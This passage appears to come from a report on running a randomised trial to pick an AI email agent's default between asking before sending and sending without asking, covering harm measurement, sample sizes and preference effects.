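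With noisy answers, the segmented default would give 67 percent of users the behaviour they want, compared with 60 percent under the pooled default. It would still do more harm on average, because wrongly sending an email without asking does five times as much harm as asking a needless question. A trial that counted only matches or satisfied users would therefore lead the developer to choose the wrong default, so the trial needs to measure the harm directly. The developer could ask users, a day after each email in a random sample, whether the agent should have checked first or whether its question was worth answering, and how many minutes any mistake took to fix. Follow-up messages that correct or apologise for an earlier one would give a rough measure of the harm to recipients.

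The number of users the trial needs depends on how well the opening questions separate people. It would need about 30 users per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in matches from 60 to 90 percent, and about 750 per arm for a rise from 60 to 67 percent. Measuring the effect on a small class, or on rare but serious mistakes, would take thousands of users. The analysis should count users in the arm they started in even if they change the setting or leave, since leaving may be the clearest sign that a default failed.

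After three months, the developer should ask all users to choose a setting, with no option preselected. If users in the three arms make similar choices, the defaults haven't changed their preferences much, and the developer can judge the opening questions against those choices. If most users choose the setting their arm gave them, the default has partly shaped their preferences, so the developer can't use their choices to show that the default was right.
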